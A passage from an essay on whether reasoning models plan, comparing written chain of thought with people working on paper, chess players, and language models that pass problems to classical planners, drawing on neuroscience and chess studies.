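People's accounts of their reasoning have a similar weakness. In *Evidence from formal logical reasoning*, Kean, Fung and colleagues (2026) scanned people while they worked out rules for lists of numbers, judged syllogisms and solved pattern puzzles. The brain's language areas showed little or no response, as in the studies Mahowald and colleagues reviewed. Two people with severe aphasia, who scored at or below chance on tests of sentence comprehension, performed normally on the number rules and the pattern puzzles.

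When people explain a plan aloud, they are probably translating work they did in another form. A reasoning model's text can be just as inaccurate an explanation of how the model reached its answer, but the model also uses the text as working memory for the next step, which makes it more like notes on paper than speech.

### Paper, chess and borrowed planners

Defining planning as a search over known transitions leaves open where the system that plans begins and ends. Separating the jobs involved in a search makes the hard cases easier to judge:

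| Case | What chooses the next option to examine | What works out where it leads | What stores intermediate results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person with pencil and paper | The person | The person | Paper |
| Chess player | The player | The player | The player's memory |
| Reasoning model | The network | The network | Its own text |
| Modular Agentic Planner | The network and outside code | The network | Outside code |
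| Language model with a classical planner | The planner | The planner | The planner |

Someone who finds a route through 15 rooms by listing them and crossing off dead ends is planning, even if they would get lost without the paper. The paper only stores what they decide to write. If this is planning, using text can't disqualify a reasoning model, because the program that runs the model contains no knowledge of the rooms and no rule for searching them.

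The chess player seems to support a stricter standard, because players may not try out moves on the board or write notes. But the ban on moving the pieces separates considering an action from taking it, and written reasoning also keeps the two separate. A model that writes "room 2 leads to room 4" hasn't moved the visitor. An agent that opens a door to see what is behind it is exploring, which is useful but different from planning.

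Chess bans notes, which makes it a test of unaided ability, like a closed-book exam. A model has to take that test without a chain of thought, which would be a fair test of a narrower skill. Even strong players don't make all their decisions immediately. In *Time Spent Thinking in Online Chess Reflects the Value of Computation*, Russek, Acosta-Kane and colleagues (2025) analysed more than 12 million games and found that players think longer in positions where additional computation is more valuable. Stronger players showed this pattern more.

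A language model that hands its problem to a classical planner is a different case. When GPT-5.4 translated problems into PDDL in La Malfa and colleagues' tests, the planner selected what to examine and computed the results. The combined system planned, and GPT-5.4 contributed an accurate description of the problem, like a driver who types an address into a navigation system. MAP divides the search between the network and the code, so GPT-4 is only partly responsible for its success.

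A model that writes its own search program and runs it is an intermediate case. It has to understand the problem well enough to choose a method that will work, which takes a kind of foresight, but the program explores the branches. Corrêa and colleagues tested reasoning models without such tools, so those models did the search for their plans themselves.
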